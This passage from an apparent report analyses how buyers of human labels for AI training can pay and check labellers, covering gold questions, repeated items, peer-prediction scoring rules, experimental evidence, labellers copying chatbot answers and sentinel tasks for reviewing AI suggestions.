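where *n* is the number of answers inspected and *D* measures how differently the two labellers' answers are distributed. When opinion on most items is close to evenly split, *D* is close to zero and each extra check helps very little.

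On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 answers per labeller to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. These are best-case figures, since they are for a checker who knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer. In Liu and colleagues' example, a labeller produces 1,000 labels a week and the buyer assesses the labeller weekly, so an expert would have to redo a few hundred labels each week. The buyer might as well hire the expert to do the labelling, but someone would then have to check the expert's work.

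Expert checks can still catch very careless labellers. The number of checks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in care, so catching someone who guesses every answer takes about a twenty-fifth as many checks as catching someone who guesses a fifth of the time. That would be between 4 and 20 answers, which a buyer can afford. The estimate is a problem mainly for buyers who want to base pay on small differences in attention.

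A buyer can also check only comparisons with an obvious winner, as the gold-question procedure does, though this reveals little about how carefully labellers judge close ones. Or it can treat its own view as correct, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT when it screened applicants by their agreement with its researchers. Coyne adds that the researchers also graded the answers applicants wrote to sensitive requests. Using the researchers' view as the standard gives every question a definite answer, but it tests whether labellers share the researchers' judgement as well as whether they pay attention.

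### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose that the buyer repeat some items later in the batch and count how often the labeller gives the same answer both times. This check needs neither an expert nor a known correct answer. Surveys often use the same technique.

As before, η is the fraction of items that a labeller treats with care instead of flipping a coin. Two coin flips match half the time. Even careful people sometimes change their minds, so two careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (the Greek letter delta) is zero for someone whose preferences never waver. The chance of a match on a repeated item is therefore

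η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful labeller matches 95% of the time, one who is careful with 80% of items matches 86%, and one who always flips a coin matches 50%. The buyer can estimate η by solving the formula for it using the observed match rate.

The formula doesn't contain the share of people who prefer each answer, so the check works as well on contested questions as on obvious ones, provided each labeller's own view is stable. When 60% of people prefer A, careful and random labellers differ by 45 percentage points on this check and by 2 points on the expert check. Liu and colleagues find that repeating questions works better than even the best-case expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, with the largest advantage on the dataset where opinion is most evenly split. But the buyer has to pay for the repeated labels and space them out so that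 labellers don't just remember what they chose.

All of this assumes that careless labellers answer at random. A labeller could instead pick the longer answer every time, without reading either.

| Labeller | Same answer both times | Estimate of η if the buyer assumes δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful with every item | 95% | 1 |
| Careful with 80%, coin flips on the rest | 86% | 0.8 |
| Careful with every item, but with less settled views (δ = 0.28) | 86% | 0.8 |
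| Coin flips throughout | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 1.11 |

The lazy labeller gets a perfect score and so looks more careful than a careful one. If the buyer pays *b* for a match on one repeated item, careful work is worth 0.95*b* − $4, while the lazy rule is worth at least *b* − $1. The lazy rule is worth at least $3 more at any bonus, and the gap grows as the bonus rises. So a contract based only on self-consistency is not incentive compatible once labellers think of a rule like this, which is easy to do.

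The buyer can block some of these rules. Swapping the positions of the two answers when a question is repeated catches a labeller who always picks the one on the left, because they will contradict themselves every time. Swapping doesn't catch a labeller who always picks the longer answer. For that, the buyer needs gold questions on which the longer answer is plainly worse. A few would be enough, since this labeller would get all of them wrong, but the buyer has to guess which shortcuts labellers are using. It is probably best to use repeated items to detect random answers and a small set of gold questions to detect systematic ones.

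The table also shows the opposite error, in which a careful labeller with less settled views gets the same score as one who guesses a fifth of the items. This is probably a serious problem for questions about values, where fewer people have settled views. In the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, and removing the most inconsistent labellers shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A buyer who pays or hires by consistency may therefore change which views end up in the data. A consistency bonus also rewards dishonesty when a labeller rereads an item and changes their mind, because they earn more by repeating their first answer.

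### An experiment with realistic and obvious checks

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* also reports an experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific, which tested how much it matters that gold questions look like ordinary ones. Each of the 90 labellers saw nine pairs of chatbot answers to risky requests and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions. Half of the labellers saw realistic gold questions, which the researchers had selected with a reward model. The other half saw the same two questions, each with an added sentence that labelled it an attention check and gave the answer to pick.

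Both groups had the same contract, with a fixed payment and a bonus of half that amount for getting both gold questions right. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure quality by accuracy on those pairs.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
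| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Labellers who passed did better on the other questions than those who failed in both groups, and the gap was wider with realistic gold questions than with instructed checks. This is to be expected, because anyone who notices the added instruction can pass an instructed check without comparing the answers. The instruction may also conflict with the task. In one of the two questions, the instruction was to pick the answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, so someone who concentrated on safety and overlooked the instruction would have failed.

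But the sample is too small to establish that realistic questions work better. Each person answered seven questions, so the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a question per labeller. If the answers are independent, that difference has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people passed or failed, so it could easily be chance. The 11-point gap is stronger evidence that realistic gold questions identify less accurate labellers, although two questions reveal little about any one person, and someone who guesses both will pass a quarter of the time.

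The paper interprets the wider gap as a sign that realistic gold questions influence labellers' behaviour more. The gap doesn't show this, because it is between people who passed and people who failed under the same contract. Careful people would do better on both the gold questions and the others even if the bonus affected no one. If the bonus made everyone careful, the gap might even disappear. The experiment therefore tests screening (how well gold questions pick out good labellers), not incentives. Testing incentives would require randomly offering some labellers the bonus and others the same pay without conditions, then comparing the average accuracy of everyone in each group.

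## Paying for agreement when no answer is known

Gold questions only work when the buyer is sure of the answers, and repeated questions don't detect a labeller who always picks the longer answer. A buyer without an answer key can instead compare labellers' answers with one another. Payment rules that do this are called peer prediction. They suit labelling because buyers often collect several labels for each item anyway. However, labellers can agree for reasons unrelated to careful work.

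### Paying for a match

The simplest rule pays two labellers when they give the same answer to the same item. Suppose the question is whether a post is harmful, and half of the posts are. The careful labellers in the running example are each right 90% of the time. Two of them match if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Someone who guesses matches a careful labeller half the time. Care raises the chance of a match by 0.32 and costs the labeller an extra $3. If the buyer scores one item per batch, a match therefore has to pay at least $3 / 0.32, or about $9.38.

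But labellers who all answer "yes" to everything would collect the full $9.38 every time and spend only $1 of effort, which leaves them $8.38. Careful labellers collect $7.69 on average and spend $4 of effort, which leaves them $3.69.

If one answer is much more common than the other, labellers can agree without coordinating. When 95% of posts are harmless, someone who calls everything harmless matches a careful colleague 86% of the time, compared with 82% for someone who works carefully. No payment for matching, however large, then makes care worthwhile. Fining people for mismatches doesn't help either, because careful labellers have more of them. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) studies a rule with both a reward and a penalty, and expresses individual rationality and incentive compatibility as limits on the ratio between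 the two. The buyer can satisfy both constraints by adjusting the ratio in some cases, but not in all.

### Scoring an answer as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, looked for a payment rule under which people would report unusual experiences honestly. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of customers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied customer suspects that the product is bad, but still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied. If customers are paid for matching the next customer's report, the dissatisfied customer does better by claiming to be satisfied.

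Their solution treats each report as a forecast of someone else's report. If a customer reports dissatisfaction, the buyer calculates a 54% chance that the next report is positive, compared with 71% if the customer reports satisfaction. The buyer then scores this forecast against another customer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the best average score for stating the true probabilities. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A dissatisfied customer believes the 54% forecast, and the buyer will use it if the customer reports honestly. That customer loses about 0.69 points on average with an honest report, and about 10% more with a false one.

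Customers don't have to calculate anything, but the buyer has to know all these probabilities and the customers have to share the buyer's beliefs about them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to answers from language models, calls this shared-belief assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. Customers can also still do better by all reporting satisfaction, whatever their experience. Each then loses 0.34 points, compared with an average of about 0.63 when everyone is honest.

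The rule in Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, doesn't require the buyer to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers that are more common than people predicted score highly. This can reward minority views because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose people who prefer answer B think 45% of people prefer B, while those who prefer A think only 30% do. Someone who prefers B expects the true share to be 45% and the average prediction to be about 37%, so they expect B to be more common than predicted.

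### Subtracting the agreement that guessing would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that Prelec's guarantee requires very many people to answer each question, while buyers of labels want only a few per item. Their rule works with two labellers per item, as long as each labels several items.

Suppose Ana and Ben both label one post, and each also labels a post the other hasn't seen. Ana gains a point if their answers to the shared post match. She loses a point if her answer to her other post matches Ben's answer to his. The posts they didn't share are unrelated, so any agreement there reflects only how often they each say "yes" in general.

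If half of the posts are harmful and both labellers are careful, Ana's expected score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If she flips a coin, she matches Ben half the time on both comparisons and scores zero on average. If everyone always says "yes", they match on both comparisons every time and also score zero. Each point must again be worth about $9.38 to cover the extra $3 that careful work costs, but labellers can no longer earn this money by always giving the same answer.

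More generally, if a share *h* of the posts is harmful and both labellers are right with probability *p*, the expected score is

2(2*p* − 1)² × *h*(1 − *h*).

(The formula printed in the paper leaves out the 2.) The score shrinks as one answer becomes more common, so each point has to pay more:

| Share of posts with the more common answer | Match rate, careful | Match rate, always giving the common answer | Expected score for careful work | Pay needed per point |
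|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | $9.38 |
| 80% | 82% | 74% | 0.20 | $14.65 |
| 95% | 82% | 86% | 0.06 | $49.34 |

In the last row, a labeller who finds a harmful post expects a careful colleague to agree only 36% of the time, so paying simply for matches would lead the labeller to call it harmless. But colleagues call only 14% of unrelated posts harmful. The honest answer therefore scores 0.36 − 0.14 = 0.22 on average, while "harmless" scores 0.64 − 0.86 = −0.22.

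Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if labellers differ in accuracy. Guessing is still an equilibrium, because care earns nothing when everyone else guesses. If every item has some chance of going to someone who is honest regardless of pay, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, and the buyer doesn't need to know who that person is. This could still be expensive. If one peer in ten is reliably careful and the rest guess, care raises the expected score by only 0.032, so the buyer would have to pay $93.75 per point to make care worthwhile.

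The proof also assumes that labellers who make no effort learn nothing about the item. That isn't true of chatbot answers, since anyone can see which is longer. Suppose the buyer shuffles which answer appears on the left, and every labeller picks the longer one. They then match on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so they score 0.5, compared with 0.32 for careful work. This is probably the rule's most serious weakness for preference labels.

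### Negative scores and base pay

With one scored item, a careful labeller's score is +1 with probability 0.41, zero with probability 0.50 and −1 with probability 0.09. At $9.38 a point, they earn $3 on average but owe the buyer $9.38 about one time in eleven. That $3 doesn't cover the $4 of effort, so the job isn't worth accepting on these terms.

The buyer can fix this by adding a constant to every payment, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Miller and colleagues show that a suitable constant can satisfy the ex ante, interim or ex post version of individual rationality. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding one point to every score is enough to prevent negative payments. How much this costs the buyer depends on the labeller's outside option:

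| Outside option | Base pay | Pay for a score of +1, 0 or −1 | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $11.00 | $20.38, $11.00 or $1.62 | $14.00 | $0 |
| $2, if the buyer could charge labellers | $3.00 | $12.38, $3.00 or −$6.38 | $6.00 | $0 |
| $2, with limited liability | $9.38 | $18.75, $9.38 or $0 | $12.38 | $6.38 |

The buyer pays no more than in the first best when the labeller's outside option is $10, but limited liability more than doubles the expected pay when it is $2. The same labeller kept a rent of 75 cents when the buyer had one gold question, so not knowing the answer costs the buyer another $5.63 per batch.

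The buyer can avoid most of this by scoring more items. Suppose it scores 100 items at 9.4 cents a point and pays a base of $3. A labeller's total pay is negative only if they lose more than 32 points, and even a guesser's score typically varies by only about 7 points around zero. The buyer can therefore pay nothing when the total is negative without noticeably changing the incentives, and expected pay falls back to $6. Each of the 100 items needs a second label, which is cheap only if the buyer wanted one anyway.

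Another way to reduce the noise is to compare each labeller with everyone. In 2018, Hu, Liang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*. The buyer estimates the right answer to each item from all the labels, then pays a fixed base plus a bonus that depends on how well the labeller's answers match the estimates. If the estimates are nearly always right, they work like gold questions, and the bonus in the running example falls from $9.38 to $7.50. The method also adjusts pay according to how labellers respond, so the buyer doesn't have to know how much effort it takes them to be careful. But it depends on most labellers already being honest, because if they all answer "yes", the estimated answer will be "yes" too.

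Miller and colleagues also describe a version in which the raters fund one another's payments, so the buyer pays nothing overall. Raters with equally good information then expect to gain nothing, so nobody with a worthwhile alternative would take part for the money. The buyer could collect deposits in advance to stop raters from refusing to pay what they owe. This might work for points on a review site, but a labeller who loses a deposit has in effect paid to work, which limited liability is supposed to prevent.

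### Comparisons, rankings and attitudes to risk

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats items as interchangeable, but comparisons between chatbot answers are related. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z will probably prefer X to Z. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use this tendency to design a rule for comparison data. Suppose Ana compares X with Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Cara compares Z with X. Each reports whether the first answer in their pair is better. Ana gains if her report matches Ben's and loses if it matches Cara's.

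If Ana prefers X, she has reason to think that X is strong and Y is weak. Z is then more likely to beat Y in Ben's comparison than to beat X in Cara's, so Ben is more likely than Cara to say that the first answer is better. Ana therefore expects to gain by reporting that her first answer, X, is better. If she prefers Y, she expects to gain by reporting the opposite, for the same reason. Suppose all rankings are equally likely and each labeller judges a pair correctly 90% of the time. At one point per match, Ana's expected score for honest work is about 0.21, so each point has to be worth about $14. Her expected score was 0.32 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule because Ben had judged the same item as Ana.

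The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. The proof assumes that if most people prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, an even larger majority prefers X to Z. A dataset of sushi preferences didn't fit this assumption perfectly, but honesty still paid better than misreporting. Each labeller needs to judge only one pair, although the buyer may need up to six times as many comparisons to complete the triangles.

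All these guarantees concern average scores. But risk-averse labellers care about more than the average, and if a buyer gives a bonus only to top scorers, every labeller cares about their chance of a top score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that lying can then be worthwhile. One of their examples is the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer. If an answer makes up a share *r* of the answers labellers give, a match on it earns 1/*r* points.

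Suppose one in eight posts is harmful and labellers are right 90% of the time, so they call 20% of posts harmful. A match on "harmful" then earns 5 points and a match on "harmless" earns 1.25.

| Strategy | Chance of 5 points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 11% | 1.44 |
| Calls every post harmful | 20% | 1.00 |

Honest labelling earns the highest score on average, but someone who needs 5 points for a bonus does better by calling everything harmful. Zhang and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives labellers at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers a higher score, whatever their attitude to risk.

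A simple way to achieve this is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example, the honest labeller would win 29% of the time and the other 20%. Because there are only two possible results, each labeller cares only about the chance of winning. But the lottery adds luck. If the buyer ran it separately for each item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the buyer would need a little more than twice as many scored items to distinguish careful labellers from guessers as well as without the lottery. A risk-averse labeller would also want higher average pay to accept the lottery, so a rule that protects incentive compatibility can make individual rationality more expensive.

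For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues propose a less noisy rule called enforced agreement. The buyer decides in advance how many of each labeller's answers should be "yes", say 50 out of 100. If someone says "yes" more often, the buyer changes randomly chosen answers to "no" before counting matches. A labeller who says "yes" to everything therefore does no better than one who guesses. With more than two possible answers, honesty still gives the best average score under this rule, but the stronger guarantee no longer holds.

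Many earlier payment rules assume that labellers report everything they have learned, but someone who has studied four chatbot answers in detail may only have to rank them. For such cases, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, propose that the buyer pay for each pair of answers that two labellers put in the same order. Four answers make six pairs, so two labellers who disagree about one pair are paid for the other five.

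This pays for simple agreement, which worked badly for harmful posts. It works better for rankings because, before anyone reads the answers, each is equally likely to be the better one, so labellers have no common response to fall back on. If labellers expect that a peer is more likely than not to agree with them on each pair, ranking honestly gives them the best chance of reaching any given score. Honest ranking also pays the most of any equilibrium if labellers can't coordinate on an outside ordering, such as the order of the answers on the screen. A buyer can shuffle that order, but labellers could still coordinate by ranking the answers from longest to shortest.

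### Making pay independent of the peer

If Ana is right 90% of the time and her peer Ben only 80%, they match on 74% of shared items. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule her expected score falls from 0.32 to 0.24, and at $9.38 a point she earns $2.25 instead of $3 for the same work. Goel and Faltings (2019) consider this unfair and offer an alternative in *Deep Bayesian Trust*.

The buyer starts by giving gold questions to a few labellers, mixed with ordinary items, and measures their accuracy. It then gives some of the same ordinary items to a second group and works out that group's accuracy from how often the two groups agree. The second group's answers can serve to assess a third group, and so on. Suppose the buyer knows that Ben is right 80% of the time and sees that Ana matches him on 74% of their shared items. If half of the true answers are "yes" and Ana's accuracy is *a*, then

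0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.74,

so *a* is 0.9. With a peer who is right 90% of the time, she would match on 82% of items, and the calculation would again give 0.9. Her expected pay depends on her own accuracy and not on who her peer is.

For questions with two possible answers, a labeller's score is their accuracy on items where the truth is "yes", plus their accuracy where it is "no", minus 1. A careful labeller who is 90% accurate on both scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, while a labeller who flips a coin or always says "yes" scores zero. To cover the $3 extra cost of care, the buyer has to pay $3 / 0.8 = $3.75 for a full point. The pay doesn't have to rise when honest peers are rare, because the buyer can still use a peer who reverses every answer by correcting for the reversal. The buyer leaves guessers out of the chain because their answers are useless.

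Goel and Faltings prove that careful, honest work is a labeller's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as each person works in the same way throughout a batch. The proof assumes a large number of shared items, but in simulations the method ranked honest labellers above the others with only about 30 shared items. Giving gold questions to five people was then enough to start a chain that reached hundreds more. In a preliminary study on Mechanical Turk, workers paid by this method spent longer on difficult language questions and answered more accurately.

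The method also assumes that labellers' mistakes are independent. If Ana and Ben both fall for the same falsehood, their agreement makes Ana look more accurate than she is. Every item must also have a right answer, so the method suits spotting errors in code but not choosing between poems.

### What people did in an experiment

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that people will choose it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they do with 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk. Players imagined they were children at Halloween who had each secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house. Two types of house gave out the sweets in different proportions, so a player who got M&M's had reason to think that others had too. Each player told a clown which sweet they had received, truthfully or not, and the clown paid them based on how their claims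 compared. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of one another's earlier claims.

The researchers used four versions of a payment rule by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that builds on the work of Miller and colleagues:

| Version | Pay per round if everyone makes the same claim | Expected pay per round if everyone is honest | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
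|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim pays best | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Both claims pay equally | $1.50 | $0.98 | About 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Identical claims pay badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

Another group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round.

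Defenders of peer prediction can correctly reply that Gao and colleagues tested an older rule, and that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays nothing extra for blind agreement. But blind agreement already paid poorly in the fourth version, and that didn't make people honest. Only 16% of its players told the truth throughout, and about a quarter ended up claiming M&M's every time, even though their groups didn't settle on it. Removing the reward for coordination seems to have stopped the coordination without giving people a clear reason to be honest. The payment table for four players was complicated, and in the third version more than half of the players used a strategy close to random.

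An important difference from labelling is that players knew what sweet they had without doing any work. Flat pay was enough to make most of them honest, but it wouldn't have made them read two long chatbot answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better when honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. They also told players that false claims were acceptable, and had the same people play together repeatedly. A buyer of labels can change a labeller's peers for every item and keep their answers hidden, which should make coordination harder.

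Other evidence is limited. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when Prelec's rule rewarded honesty. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such rules and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Lehmann mainly blames the rules' complexity, since an incentive can't work if people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. A buyer could tell labellers that honesty pays best, but the labellers would have to trust the buyer. They would also find it hard to predict their earnings, and so to judge whether the job is worth taking.

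### Minority views and unusual knowledge

Critics object that paying for agreement penalises people who hold minority views. This is clearly true of simple matching, which also penalises expertise. Lehmann imagines a labeller who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but doubts that others will. The labeller can expect to earn more by writing "lynx", so the buyer loses the detail that made this labeller worth hiring.

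Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule resolves only part of the objection. It protects labellers whose answer is rare in the batch as a whole, such as "harmful" when most posts are harmless, but not those who know that most people disagree with them about a particular item. In the earlier example, where 60% of people prefer answer A, a labeller who prefers B is still 20 percentage points more likely to match by answering A. If neither answer is more common across the batch, the expected deduction is the same for both. At $9.38 per point scored, answering honestly then costs the labeller $1.88, the same as under simple matching.

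This matters less for factual questions, where careful people mostly find the same answer and rarely know in advance that they will be in the minority. The rules for comparisons and rankings likewise treat disagreement as noise around a shared order of quality. That may be reasonable for translations, but it is much less so for political or moral questions, where people with unusual values usually know it. They can't expect a peer to agree with them on each pair, so the ranking rule no longer guarantees that honest answers earn the most.

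Prelec's rule comes closest to meeting the objection, because it compares each answer's popularity with the popularity people predicted for it on that same question. An opinion held by 20% of people can score well if people predicted that only 10% would hold it. But the buyer has to collect predictions as well as answers, from many more people than usually label one item. That might be practical for a survey of a few hundred contested questions, but hardly for hundreds of thousands of routine comparisons.

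## When labellers can copy an AI's answer

A labeller who wants to avoid work can now often get a better answer from an AI system than by guessing. Sometimes the buyer provides an AI suggestion, such as a box around a pedestrian, and the labeller has to correct any mistakes. Yin, Su and Li (2026) note in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that labelling tools such as Labelbox and Label Studio support this way of working. In other cases, the buyer wants the labeller's own judgement, but the labeller asks a chatbot without permission.

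Copying weakens any bonus that depends on known answers. In the running example, the bonus has to be at least the $3 extra cost of care divided by the extra chance of passing the check. Suppose the labeller's outside option is worth $10 and copying a chatbot takes as little effort as guessing:

| Alternative to careful work | Chance of passing | Bonus needed | Expected pay for careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
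| Guessing | 50% | $7.50 | $14 |
| Copying a fairly good chatbot | 80% | $30 | $27 |
| Copying a better one | 85% | $60 | $54 |
| Copying one as accurate as a careful person | 90% | None is large enough | – |

In the second and third rows, base pay is already zero, so limited liability leaves the labeller with a rent of $13 or $40. When the chatbot is as accurate as a careful person, a buyer with factual questions should probably use the chatbot directly. But if the buyer wants to know what people prefer, an answer that a labeller copied from a chatbot has no value.

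### How many people use chatbots unasked

The best recent measurements come from online surveys with written answers. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded when they copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted at least as many times as there were written questions, or admitted to using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

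The Prolific figure is consistent with *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a keystroke study of 928 people on that platform between May and July 2025. About 9% of them submitted text they couldn't have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. The Mechanical Turk figure is harder to interpret. Two-fifths of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts. Some of those who admitted to using AI may also have been clicking at random.

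*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that some participants use chatbots innocently, for example to translate instructions, while others have an AI agent complete the entire study. Such agents weren't widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data, so the figures may well be higher now.

Attempts to stop people from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it and flagged none of them for doing so, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask. That difference could easily be chance. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

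Mistaken accusations can also cost honest workers their pay. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Seventeen of those 44 rejected submissions and seven withheld pay. The signs they relied on most were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower than the others, taking a median of ten minutes rather than six. A buyer who rejects fast work may therefore penalise quick, honest people and miss many who use chatbots.

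None of these studies measured AI use in preference labelling, where it is harder to detect because a labeller who clicks on an answer pastes nothing and leaves no writing to examine. Futurism reports a Mercor spokeswoman as saying that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI answers, but the article gives no number.

### The contracting paradox

When the buyer supplies an AI's suggestions, labellers can easily copy them, but their job is to find the AI's mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, showed in 2025 that paying people to do this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

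Yin and colleagues show why with a model. The AI's suggestion is wrong with probability *p*. The labeller chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, *e* is also the probability that the labeller catches a mistake if there is one. Effort costs *e*²/2 units of money per task, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A labeller who makes no effort submits the suggestion unchanged.

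If the buyer pays *R* for each correct answer, the labeller's expected gain is

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *Rp* and raises the cost at the rate *e*. The labeller therefore chooses *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.8, the buyer must pay *R* = 0.8/*p*:

| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay per task at *e* = 0.8 | Expected pay for copying | Effort cost at *e* = 0.8 |
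|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.84 | 3.20 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 16 | 15.84 | 15.20 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 79.20 | 0.32 |

In every row, the labeller does the same amount of checking and is 0.32 better off for it. Nearly all the pay in the last row is for answers the AI had already got right.

According to Wharton's summary of the research, a firm in this position might rationally delay using better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. It would also help if the AI's failures were predictable. Suppose an AI has a 1% error rate, all its mistakes fall within a tenth of the tasks, and labellers can tell which tenth. The error rate on those tasks is 10%, so the buyer needs to pay only 8 per correct answer there and nothing for checking the rest. Averaged over all tasks, expected pay falls from 79.84 to 0.78.

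### Why the result depends on pay never being negative

Yin and colleagues prove that, for risk-neutral labellers, any payment that is linear in the number of correct answers must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They then consider every rule under which pay depends only on which answers are correct and never falls when more of them are. Such a rule might use random checks, a pass mark or agreement with other labellers. To keep effort above a fixed level, expected pay has to be at least

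*C* × log(1/*p*),

where *C* is a positive constant that depends on the effort required. (If labellers are risk-averse, this is a minimum for the utility of the expected pay.) The logarithm grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no such rule escapes what the paper calls incentive collapse.

In the simple case, the proof starts with *w*(*x*), the expected pay when a share *x* of the submitted answers is correct. At an effort of 0.8, the labeller misses a fifth of the AI's mistakes, so 1 − *x* = 0.2*p*. Raising effort to that level is worthwhile only if *p* times the slope of *w* is at least 0.8, which means the slope must be at least 0.16/(1 − *x*). If the same rule has to work for every error rate, pay must rise at least this steeply from *p* = 1, where the AI is always wrong, to the actual value of *p*. The total rise is therefore at least 0.16 × log(1/*p*). Limited liability prevents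 pay from starting below zero, so pay at the actual value of *p* must be at least this amount.

Without limited liability, and with a 1% error rate, the buyer could pay 0.48 for a correct answer and charge the labeller 79.52 for a wrong one. The gap is still 80, so the labeller chooses the same effort of 0.8, but expected pay is only 0.32, which exactly covers the cost of that effort. Few people would accept such terms for a task worth pennies, even if the terms were legal.

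The logarithm also grows slowly. At a 1% error rate, the minimum is about 0.74 per task, far below the 79.84 in the table. A buyer who knows the error rate can get close to this minimum by tailoring the payment rule to it. For example, the buyer could pay about 97.5 for a batch of 100 tasks if every answer is correct, and nothing otherwise. The labeller again chooses an effort of 0.8, and pay averages 0.80 per task. But nearly one in five labellers who work this carefully would earn nothing, and the buyer would have to verify all 100 answers. For a batch of any fixed size, the cost still rises without limit as the AI improves.

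### Sentinel tasks

A buyer could avoid paying for the AI's correct answers by rewarding labellers only for the mistakes they correct. But if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the buyer would have to verify about 100 answers to find each mistake. Yin and colleagues propose that the buyer instead mix in sentinel tasks at random. These are tasks where the buyer already knows the right answer and knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong. The labeller earns a bonus for each sentinel they correct. Sentinels are like gold questions, except that a labeller who copies the AI's suggestion is certain to fail them.

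If a share ρ (the Greek letter rho) of the tasks are sentinels and the bonus is *b*, the labeller expects to gain

ρ*be* − *e*²/2,

and so chooses *e* = ρ*b*. With a sentinel rate of 10%, an effort of 0.8 requires a bonus of 8. The labeller earns it on 10% × 0.8 = 8% of tasks, so the expected cost is 0.64 per task. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the calculation, and the cost is the same at 20%, 1% or any other rate.

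The labeller nets 0.32 per task after effort. If the outside option is worth more than that, the buyer has to add base pay, which doesn't affect the incentive to check. A lower sentinel rate with a larger bonus would cost the same on average but make pay less predictable.

With sentinels, labellers also don't need to know how good the AI is, because their effort depends on the announced rate and bonus. This is an advantage because they may misjudge the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect effort. Under payment for accuracy, someone who thinks the AI errs half as often as it does will make half the effort.

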